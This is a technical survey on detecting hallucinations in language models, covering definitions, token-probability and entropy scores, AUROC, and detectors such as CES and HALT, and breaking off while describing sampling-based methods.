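# Detecting hallucinations in language models: token scores, unlabelled data, and answers with and without a source text

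## What a hallucination detector has to decide

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting one small piece after another, and the result is usually fluent whether or not it is right. Researchers use the word hallucination for generated content that is false, or that a supplied source text does not support. A hallucination detector scores a model's answer, or each part of it, and the score should be high where the content is hallucinated. Whoever runs the chatbot can then hold back the high-scoring answers or send them to a person for checking. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that organisations often run these systems at a scale too large for people to check every answer.

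The definition joins two different failures with an "or", and most of the confusion in this field starts there.

### True, supported, both or neither

If a model is asked where the 2024 Summer Olympics took place, with nothing else in the prompt, "Paris" is a true answer. *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), has a short passage in which the Games took place on Mars. If the prompt includes that passage and asks where the Games took place according to it, the passage fully supports the false answer "Mars". "Paris" is still true of the world, but it contradicts the passage, and *HalluLens* counts it as the hallucinated answer.

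Real cases are less silly. A customer-service bot that answers from an outdated refund policy gives supported, false answers all day.

The two senses have separate histories. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers kept that sense and counted any phrase the document did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. As models grew more capable, people began using the word for false statements in general. Liu and colleagues illustrate the resulting confusion with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because the passage does not support it, while a researcher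 who works on open-domain questions might accept it as true.

In closed-book detection, the model answers from what it learned in training, and neither it nor the detector gets a source text, so the detector has to decide whether the answer is true. In context-grounded detection, both get a source text, and the detector has to decide whether that text supports the answer. Examples include summarisation and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and places them in the prompt. Some fact-checking systems fit neither term because the model answers from memory and the detector then looks up evidence. Bang and colleagues describe errors as generally easy to verify against a supplied text and hard to verify without one, but whether detectors actually perform better with a text has to be tested.

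Context-grounded detection also has to deal with claims that the source doesn't address. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, had annotators mark each sentence of an answer as Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary, and they treat both Contradicted and Not Mentioned as unfaithful to the source. The unified definition of Liu and colleagues is more lenient. It requires at least one claim that is false according to the evaluator's chosen reference, and it counts a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown. In one of their examples, Freedonia, a fictional country, has no capital according to the retrieved document. A model that invents a capital has hallucinated, but its claim that Freedonia has two million inhabitants is unknown. Under the labels that Chen and colleagues use, the population claim would presumably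 be Not Mentioned and so count as unfaithful. A detector built on one rule and tested on the other will therefore lose points on such claims even when it has read the source correctly.

In the closed-book setting, Bang and colleagues make a different distinction, between hallucination and factual error. A hallucination is inconsistent with what the model had access to, meaning its training data or its input, whereas a factual error conflicts with an outside authority on how the world is. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, in 2021. The answer is wrong but agrees with the training data, so they call it a factual error and not a hallucination. A model that describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, has hallucinated. The distinction matters in practice because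 declining to answer when unsure makes a model hallucinate less but does not update its knowledge.

The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore draw their questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models were trained on. Much of the detection literature does not make the distinction. Bouchard and Chauhan, for example, define a hallucination as any nonfactual content, which includes the Tokyo answer. The definition matters for detectors that rely on a model's own confidence, because a model will often assign high probability to an outdated fact that it learned thoroughly.

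Researchers do not all define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations the same way. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data and intrinsic if it conflicts with the input. Chen and colleagues call content intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the supplied text and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from that text.

### What a model computes as it writes

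Most detectors work from numbers that the model produces on the way to its answer. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a raw number, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ of a vocabulary of $V$ tokens into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

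Suppose only three tokens were possible after "The 2024 Games took place in", with logits of 4 for "Paris", 2 for "Tokyo" and 1 for "Mars". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A score computed from raw logits can therefore differ from any score computed from probabilities.

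The system then picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. When the choice is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

Each layer of a language model outputs a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer, which represents the token in its context. In the models that detection researchers use, this vector is typically a few thousand numbers long. The model multiplies the last layer's vector by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Researchers build detectors on hidden states in the hope that the vectors contain some information about truth that is lost when the model chooses the next token.

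A model also computes all these quantities for text that it only reads. Researchers can give it a prewritten answer, called a teacher-forced answer, and record how probable the model makes each token. The result describes how that model processes text written by someone else. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks shape detection results, that a detector changes the signal when it runs an answer through a separate "inspector" model. They want authors to report this substitution and not present it as access to the model that wrote the answer.

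### Tokens, entities, sentences and whole answers

A detector may score each token, each entity (a name, a date or another short meaningful unit), each sentence, or the whole answer. The choice matters most for long answers, which tend to mix true and false material. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) uses biographies written by ChatGPT. One contains the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." The date is right but the place is wrong. Labelling the whole sentence as hallucinated would include the correct date, while labelling each entity would mark only "Ramos Mejia" as wrong. The 157 biographies average 120 entities each, and 15% of the entities are hallucinated, or about 18 per biography. A single label for a whole biography would not show which entities are wrong.

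Fine scores convert into coarse ones. Yeh and colleagues average the scores of an entity's tokens to get a score for the entity:

$$y_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in e_k} y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $n_k$ is the number of tokens in entity $e_k$. The same can be done for a sentence or an answer, but the rule of combination then does a lot of work. Take an answer of 20 tokens in which one wrong token scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The average is 0.14, which looks harmless, and the maximum is 0.9.

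Token scores can be converted into a verdict on the whole answer, but Belikova and Rykov note that finding the faulty words from such a verdict takes a further step. Several well-known methods give only a verdict on the whole answer. Yeh and colleagues had to leave out semantic entropy, which measures how far several sampled answers differ in meaning, and HaloScope, which learns from unlabelled answers, because neither produces token scores.

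Results at different levels are not comparable either, even for a single detector. Belikova and Rykov scored one prediction against annotations of characters, words, entities and sentences, using the usual metric for each, and the scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations from the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps several annotators' markings of the same answers. In 22.3% of the pairs, one annotator's marking lay inside the other's and both had marked the same number of separate stretches.

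### Kinds of access

What a detector can compute depends on what its user can get hold of.

| Access | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Text of one answer | Asking a model to state its confidence or to judge the answer |
| Several sampled answers to the same question | Measuring how far the answers agree in wording or meaning |
| Token probabilities | Probability and entropy scores for tokens or whole answers |
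| Raw logits | Energy scores |
| Hidden states or attention weights | Small classifiers and geometric scores built on the model's internals |
| Source text | Checking whether the source supports each sentence or claim |
| Truth labels for past answers | Training any of the above on known right and wrong answers |

A method may need the items in several rows at once. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, usually needs truth labels as well as those states. An unsupervised detector needs no labels, but it may still need fitting to a collection of answers, as HaloScope does. A detector that needs neither labels nor fitting is training-free. Belikova and Rykov conclude that more supervision often improves accuracy on data like the training data, while making a detector less portable to other models and subjects.

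The labels black-box, gray-box and white-box are an unreliable guide to what access a detector needs, so it is safer to name the access itself. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors, calls methods black-box if they use only text, gray-box if they use token probabilities, and white-box if they use hidden states or attention. Bouchard and Chauhan call token probabilities white-box. *OpenHalDet* classes semantic entropy as gray-box, but the method also has a discrete version that replaces probabilities with counts of how often each meaning appears, and *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) notes that this version works from text alone.

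Users of many commercial models cannot get the raw logits, hidden states or attention weights, and for some newer models they cannot get token probabilities either. Anthropic's documentation for an OpenAI-compatible interface, in a version from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, listed requests for log probabilities as ignored and the corresponding output field as always empty. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns only that support for parameters can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. A user on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports getting none from those two models, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them. These users' reports may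 go out of date quickly, but they fit Bouchard and Chauhan's complaint that many providers withhold token probabilities. This lack of access helps explain why researchers test most detectors on open models, which anyone can download and run.

### Counting pairs: AUROC

Researchers most often compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a detector's score separates hallucinated answers from correct ones. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one.

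Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing every hallucinated answer with every correct one makes six pairs. The answer at 0.9 beats all three correct answers. The answer at 0.4 beats those at 0.2 and 0.1 and loses to the one at 0.5. The detector wins 5 pairs of 6, so its AUROC is 0.83. In general, for $n_h$ hallucinated answers with scores $s_i$ and $n_c$ correct answers with scores $t_j$,

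$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_h n_c} \sum_{i=1}^{n_h} \sum_{j=1}^{n_c} \left( \mathbb{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = t_j] \right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so that a tie counts as half a win. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 usually means that somebody has the sign backwards, for example by feeding in a confidence score, which is high for good answers.

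AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score in the example doesn't change it, and a detector whose scores all lie between 0.70 and 0.71 can have a perfect AUROC. It therefore doesn't show where to set the threshold for raising an alarm or how many false alarms would follow. It also gives every pair equal weight. When the units are entities, scoring "Ramos Mejia" above the word "on" counts as much as scoring it above "March 9, 1941", though only the comparison with the date is much evidence that the detector can find errors. Yeh and colleagues label such neutral words as correct, and partly for this reason they report a second measure that ignores correctly passed units.

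Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which range from trivia questions to program code. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the average AUROC was 0.661 for text-only methods, 0.665 for methods that use token probabilities and 0.659 for methods that use the model's internals, so richer access made almost no difference on average. Individual detectors varied much more. MIND, which is trained on hidden states without truth labels, scored 0.75 on that model, ahead of every text-only method, while CCS, which looks for a single truth-related direction in the hidden states, scored 0.57. The choice of dataset mattered at least as much. With the same model, perplexity, a simple score computed from token probabilities, reached 0.79 on Belebele, a set of multilingual multiple-choice questions, but only 0.51 on the science and mathematics problems of TheoremQA, which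 is barely better than guessing.

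## Scoring tokens by probability and entropy

The simplest detectors use the probabilities that a model already computes as it writes. If the model gave its chosen word a low probability, or spread the probability over many candidates, it may have had little basis for what it wrote. These scores take almost no extra computation, and researchers usually compare newer detectors against them. They work only to the extent that a model's uncertainty about its next word matches its uncertainty about the facts, and the two often differ.

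### The formulas

Let $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The token's negative log-probability is

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

with natural logarithms throughout. It is 0 for a token that the model was certain of, 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Many papers call this score "likelihood", although a high value means an unlikely token.

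Token entropy describes the whole distribution at that position, over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The entropy $H_t$ is the average negative log-probability expected before the token is picked. In the earlier Olympics example, "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Mars" had probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The entropy at that position is 0.52 whichever word the system picks, while the negative log-probability $s_t$ is 0.17 for "Paris" and 3.17 for "Mars". Randomly drawing an unlikely word therefore raises $s_t$ but doesn't change $H_t$.

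To score a whole answer of $T$ tokens, one could add up the $s_t$, which gives the negative log-probability of the entire text. But every extra token adds to the sum, so long answers would look suspicious merely for being long. The usual remedy is the mean, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\bar{s}}$$

Perplexity always rises when the mean rises, so the two put answers in the same order and have the same AUROC.

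Length-normalised entropy is a less settled term. In its sampling form, it averages $\bar{s}$ over $M$ answers drawn for the same question:

$$\text{LNE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{T_m}\sum_{t=1}^{T_m} s_t^{(m)}$$

With a single answer, this equals $\bar{s}$. Some researchers use the same name for a different quantity, the mean of the token entropies along one answer, $\bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$.

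The main alternative to the mean is the maximum, $\max_t s_t$ or $\max_t H_t$. For example, an answer might have five tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.98, 0.20 and 0.97, where the fourth is a wrong name. The model might then add five harmless tokens, each with probability 0.97.

| Answer | Mean negative log-probability | Perplexity | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.61 |
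| The same with five more | 0.20 | 1.22 | 1.61 |

The error is still there, but the mean score has fallen by almost half, while the maximum is unchanged. The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a long answer has more chances to contain an improbable token, and that token may come from unusual but correct wording.

### Improbable truths and probable errors

A correct statement can get a bad score just because there are many ways to put it. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of a study of biographies written by ChatGPT, gives the example of an actress who appeared in "A Bronx Tale", "Just Cause" and "Belly". The biography could list the films in any order, so after "appearing in films such as", the probability is split between several correct titles. Each title is therefore fairly improbable, and the entropy is high.

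When a model gives four equally good openings a probability of 0.25 each, the negative log-probability and the entropy are both 1.39. The values are the same when it gives four birth years 0.25 each, even though at most one of them is right. The probabilities alone can't distinguish these cases, so a detector would also need to check whether the alternatives are compatible with each other.

The reverse failure is a false statement with a high probability. A model may have learned the falsehood thoroughly, as with the outdated answer "Tokyo". *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) concedes that if a model learned incorrect data, its entropies can look the same for false answers as for true ones, in which case no test on entropies can tell them apart. A falsehood may also become probable because of what the model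 has just written. Once an answer has wrongly placed someone's birth in "Ramos", the next token, "Mejia", is also wrong but nearly certain to follow.

### HalluEntity: seventeen models, five scores

Yeh and colleagues measured how much these problems matter. They fed the 157 ChatGPT biographies described earlier through 17 open models, from phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, to the much larger Mixtral-8x22B, and averaged each model's token scores over each entity. The labels come from an older dataset of the biographies checked against Wikipedia. They used GPT-4o to transfer these labels to entities. Since Wikipedia leaves out many true facts, they searched the web where GPT-4o disagreed with the original label.

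Besides negative log-probability and entropy, they tested three scores that try to repair the basic ones. Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) deals with the wording problem. For each token it takes the model's ten likeliest alternatives and asks a second model, trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, how each compares with the original. The score is

$$-\log \frac{P_{\text{same}}}{P_{\text{same}} + P_{\text{contradicting}}}$$

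where $P_{\text{same}}$ is the total probability of the alternatives that imply the original and $P_{\text{contradicting}}$ that of the ones that contradict it. Alternatives that do neither, such as another correct film title, should drop out. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) multiplies each token's negative log-probability by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when that token is deleted, as measured by a sentence-embedding model. Focus scores only keywords, such as names, dates and nouns. It adds negative log-probability to a term that grows with entropy, after adjusting the probabilities for how common each word is, and then passes on part of the score of any earlier token to which the model paid attention.

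The table gives AUROC, precision and recall for Llama-3-8B, and the range of AUROC over all 17 models. Precision is the share of flagged entities that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated entities that the detector flags. Both depend on a threshold, which Yeh and colleagues set to give the best balance of the two.

| Score | AUROC, Llama-3-8B | AUROC, 17 models | Precision | Recall |
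|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.541–0.619 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.543–0.656 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.555–0.571 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.653–0.705 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.744–0.785 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The two basic scores detect hallucinations poorly. Since 15% of the entities are hallucinated, flagging entities at random would give a precision of 0.15, and negative log-probability reaches only 0.18. In an average biography with 18 wrong entities, it would catch about 13 and also flag about 61 correct ones. CCP is more complex but does no better, because its best threshold flags every entity.

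Using a larger model hardly improves detection. Negative log-probability has an AUROC of 0.568 with Llama-3-8B and 0.574 with Llama-3-70B, and it works best with phi-2, the smallest of the 17 models.

Focus clearly performs best, catching about 12 wrong entities and flagging about 19 correct ones per biography, but some of its lead probably comes from its keyword filter. Nouns in this dataset are hallucinated 33.6% of the time, compared with 11.7% for prepositions and similar words, so a detector does better just by ignoring those words. On names, where users most need help, Focus misses few errors but raises many false alarms. SAR raises few false alarms on names but misses many errors. Deleting "Santa" from "Santa Cruz" barely changes the sentence embedding, so SAR gives the word little weight even when the place is wrong. All five scores do badly on biographies with less than 10% of entities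 hallucinated.

The hallucination rate also rises through a sentence, from 9% in the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. Negative log-probability falls instead, so it raises more false alarms at the start of a sentence and misses more errors towards the end. It falls because a sentence can begin in many ways, but the preceding text makes its last words more predictable, even when they are wrong.

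### The first wrong token

If earlier mistakes make later ones predictable, a hallucination should be easiest to detect from token scores where it begins. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers generated from source texts, with hallucinated stretches marked by annotators. They recomputed the logits for answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Each model's answers contained 1,395 to 1,953 hallucinated stretches, with a median length of six to eight tokens. They compared non-hallucinated tokens with the first tokens of these stretches, then with the second tokens, and so on.

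For the first token, entropy reached an AUROC close to 0.8 with all four models. For later tokens, every score tested had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5. A comparison with tokens in ordinary text, grouped by position in the same way, tested whether this pattern was specific to hallucination or due to position alone.

A token-level detector based on entropy can often find where an error starts, but it will miss most of the tokens that follow. Averaging scores over the whole error also dilutes the high score of the first token. If the first of seven hallucinated tokens has a negative log-probability of 1.6 and the rest have 0.03, the mean is only 0.25.

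The 0.8 measures how well entropy separates two groups of tokens when annotators have already marked where each error begins, which a working detector would not know. Snel and Oh also found that the result varied widely between answers. They inverted any score whose average AUROC fell below 0.5, which is reasonable in an exploratory analysis but would require labels in practice.

### First-token confidence

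Short factual answers are a convenient special case, since the first word often settles the matter. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, a workshop paper of August 2026, use nothing but the entropy at that point. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable token. The method skips spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", takes the 100 highest probabilities at the first token with content, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes

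$$\varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those 100 probabilities. The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. The Paris example, with entropy 0.52, would score 0.89. This is a confidence score, so a hallucination detector would reverse the sign.

Gabriel and Wang tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of PopQA and TriviaQA, two collections of short factual questions, without a source text. Gabriel and Wang mainly compared it with semantic agreement, the share of ten extra sampled answers that match the greedy answer in meaning.

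| Confidence score | PopQA, mean AUROC | TriviaQA, mean AUROC | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Semantic agreement | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| The model's stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The lead over semantic agreement is small and was statistically significant in only three of the six pairings of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang claim to match semantic agreement, not to beat it in general. Matching it is still useful because their method needs only one answer per question, while semantic agreement needs eleven and a second model to compare their meanings.

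They also argue that first-token confidence already captures most of the information that sampling provides. It correlates with semantic agreement at 0.67 on average, and combining the two scores raises AUROC by 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. They treat this gain as marginal, but it is nearly as large as the 0.027 by which first-token confidence outperforms semantic agreement, so the extra samples seem to add some information.

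More seriously, Gabriel and Wang did not compare their score with the probability of the whole answer, so their experiment cannot rule out that perplexity does about as well on answers of a few tokens. The method also has trouble when an answer can be worded in several ways. A model asked who wrote *Hamlet* may split its probability between "William" and "Shakespeare", both of which begin a right answer. If it opens with "The play was written by", the entropy of the first word is a poor measure of its uncertainty about the author. Gabriel and Wang restrict their claims to short closed-book answers and do not expect the score to catch errors that the model makes with high confidence.

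### Calibrated Entropy Score

For answers of more than a few words, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) of Villani and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, combines the mean with the maximum. It first needs a reference collection of answers from the same model. From the entropies of all tokens in that collection, one builds a function $\hat{F}_0(z)$, the share of tokens whose entropy is at most $z$. A new answer with mean entropy $\bar{H}$ and maximum entropy $H_{\max}$ then gets the score

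$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{H}) \cdot \hat{F}_0(H_{\max})}$$

Suppose that 70% of the reference tokens have an entropy below the new answer's mean entropy, and 96% are below its maximum. The score is then $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.96} = 0.82$. Both shares are between 0 and 1, so a difference in units can't make one outweigh the other.

In the labelled version, the reference collection contains only answers that a judge has found correct. The unlabelled version uses every answer, on the argument that rare hallucinations can shift the reference function only a little. The labels make little difference. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two versions never differ by more than 0.002 in AUROC on any of eight datasets, even though hallucinations are not especially rare (the median rate is 27%). This is because $\hat{F}_0$ never falls as entropy rises, so changing the reference collection can alter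 the balance between mean and maximum but cannot reverse the order of two answers on either one.

Villani and colleagues ran ten models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, on datasets of trivia, biomedical questions, reading comprehension and arithmetic word problems, with 500 answers for each pairing and GPT-4.1-nano as the judge of correctness. They report that CES does best among the methods that need only one answer and its token probabilities. The margins are slight:

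| Model | Score | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD | DROP | GSM8K | Mean of all eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CES, unlabelled | 0.719 | 0.568 | 0.650 | 0.627 | 0.685 | 0.665 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Perplexity | 0.727 | 0.574 | 0.652 | 0.606 | 0.668 | 0.660 |
| GPT-4o-mini | CES, unlabelled | 0.636 | 0.700 | 0.744 | 0.621 | 0.669 | 0.678 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Perplexity | 0.622 | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.682 | 0.674 |

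CES gains about half a percentage point on average across the datasets, while the uncertainty on a single figure is typically around three points. It beat every other low-compute single-answer score in 43 of the 80 pairings of model and dataset. Length-normalised entropy has the same AUROC as perplexity for both models on all eight datasets, which suggests that the two scores rank answers identically here.

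Some evidence supports using more than the mean token entropy. When Villani and colleagues shifted the token entropies of right and wrong answers to have equal means, the distributions still differed significantly in all 80 pairings. But with thousands of tokens in a comparison, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Before the shift, the widest gap between the two distributions had a median of only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

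Villani and colleagues also prove that the chance of catching a hallucination approaches 1 exponentially fast as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the token entropies of a hallucinated answer are independent draws from one distribution. Snel and Oh's results are hard to reconcile with that assumption, since they found one surprising token followed by several unsurprising ones. The assumption also fits poorly with a long answer that contains a single error, because most of its tokens are correct. Villani and colleagues say that CES loses power on answers of fewer than ten tokens. They also computed its AUROCs on the same answers that they used to build the reference function, so results on new answers might be slightly lower.

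### Learning from the sequence of probabilities

CES reduces an answer to two numbers. With labelled answers, a detector can instead learn which parts of the pattern of token scores matter.

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) starts with an unsupervised baseline, the Entropy Production Rate, built from the entropies of the tokens in one answer. The supervised version splits the entropy at each token position into the contributions $-p_k \log p_k$ of the most probable token, the second most probable and so on. It takes the mean and maximum of each contribution over the answer and learns a weight for each of these values. According to the paper, the learned version outperforms the baseline on several question-answering datasets and models, and still works well with ten or fewer probabilities per token.

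*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) goes further by keeping the order of the tokens. For each token in an answer, it takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 alternatives and adds five computed values, including the entropy of the 20 and the rank of the chosen token. A small recurrent neural network with about 5 million parameters processes this sequence of numbers forwards and backwards, without access to the words themselves. The 15% of positions with the strongest internal response determine a single probability that the answer is hallucinated.

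Shapiro and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 labelled answers and tested it on ten groups of tasks, six of them absent from the training data. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct answers. Each F1 score combines precision and recall. A detector that always gave the same verdict would score about 0.33 on their test set.

| Detector, using Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities | Overall macro-F1 |
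|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.340 |
| Mean entropy of the top 20 | 0.329 |
| Logistic regression on summary statistics | 0.430 |
| HALT's network, reading forwards only | 0.600 |
| HALT | 0.670 |

A text classifier trained on the same answers scored 0.619, so the probabilities seem to contain information beyond the words themselves. Predicting hallucination from answer length gives an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.72 for HALT, so length doesn't explain HALT's result either.

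The table's macro-F1 scores exaggerate HALT's lead over perplexity. Macro-F1 needs a threshold, and Shapiro and colleagues set one per method for all ten groups together. This puts perplexity at a disadvantage, because a raw value that is normal for program code may suggest a hallucination in a summary. On RAGTruth, HALT has a macro-F1 of 0.657 and perplexity 0.260, but their AUROCs, which need no threshold, are much closer, at 0.707 and 0.630. On program code, one of the simple entropy scores beat HALT by 0.667 to 0.477.

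Shapiro and colleagues attribute the improvement to the order of the tokens. Reading in both directions does help, but the comparison with summary statistics doesn't isolate the effect of order, because those statistics also discard the values of individual tokens.

HALT does not transfer well between models. The version trained on Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drops from a score of 0.670 to 0.540 on those of Qwen2.5-7B, where weighted random guessing gets 0.507. Each model therefore needs its own detector, though Shapiro and colleagues say training takes minutes on a single graphics processor. Another drawback is that all of the answers in the ten groups are teacher-forced, so Llama was reading text from various other sources. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own answers, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD's reading-comprehension questions, but only 0.65 on CoQA's conversational questions about a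 passage and 0.59 on XSum, a set of news summaries.

### Labels and limited access

Many of these methods can run without the full distribution over the vocabulary, which commercial interfaces rarely provide. What they need instead varies.

| Method | Truth labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum negative log-probability, perplexity | None | The chosen token's, at every position |
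| Token entropy | None | All, or the top few as an approximation |
| First-token confidence | None | Top 100, at one position |
| CES, unlabelled | None, but it needs a collection of answers | All or the top few, at every position |
| CES, labelled | A collection of answers judged correct | As above |
| Entropy Production Rate, baseline | None | Top 10 or fewer, at every position |
| Entropy Production Rate, learned | Labelled answers | As above |
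| HALT | About 60,000 labelled answers | Top 20, at every position |

Cutting off the distribution after the top few tokens does fairly little harm. Across 12 models, Shapiro and colleagues found that the top 5 tokens hold 88 to 98% of the probability and the top 20 hold 95 to 99.7%. HALT scores 0.635 with five log-probabilities per token, 0.658 with ten, and 0.670 with the full twenty. The loss is mainly at the most uncertain tokens. When $K$ probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, their entropy cannot exceed $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten, so a position where hundreds of words were possible looks much like one where ten were.

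First-token confidence differs from the other scores. It needs probabilities at only one position, but Gabriel and Wang used the top 100 there and did not try smaller numbers. According to Shapiro and colleagues, interfaces usually return at most 20. The score may well still work with the top 20, given how much of the probability they hold, but someone would have to test this.

If an interface returns no probabilities, the remaining option is to run the answer through an open model and use that model's probabilities, as Yeh and colleagues did with ChatGPT's text. To see how much this substitution distorts the scores, they had three open models write biographies and compared each model's own negative log-probabilities with those from other open models. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98, and they concluded that the substitute is faithful. That conclusion may be too generous, because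 ordinary words are easy for every model to predict, which raises the correlations. The cases that matter for detection are the names and dates on which two models may have learned different things.

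## Comparing several sampled answers

Token scores do not reliably separate doubt about the facts from a choice between wordings. Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the complete answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given the same prompt, the model sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call a wrong answer a confabulation if it is also arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed.

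The user samples several answers to one question, usually ten, at a fairly high temperature, which is the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from the softmax probabilities unchanged. The answer being checked is usually generated separately, at a temperature near 0. The detector needs no truth labels, because it measures how much the samples disagree and treats strong disagreement as a sign of error.

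### Measuring disagreement

Lexical similarity compares the words. Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, define it for $N$ sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ as the average similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{LS} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N}\text{sim}(a_i, a_j)$$

The similarity function is often Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A low average score suggests a hallucination. However, Rouge-L can give a high score to answers that contradict each other and a low score to answers that agree. "He was born on March 9, 1941" and "He was born on March 9, 1951" score 0.86 because they share six of seven words, while "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" score only 0.29.

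SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, checks an answer sentence by sentence. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as sampling further outputs and measuring how far they disagree with or contradict each sentence. The simplest version counts overlapping word sequences. Others compare word embeddings, generate multiple-choice questions about the sentence, or use a prompted language model to check whether a sample supports it. Because each sentence gets its own score, the method can locate an error within a long answer.

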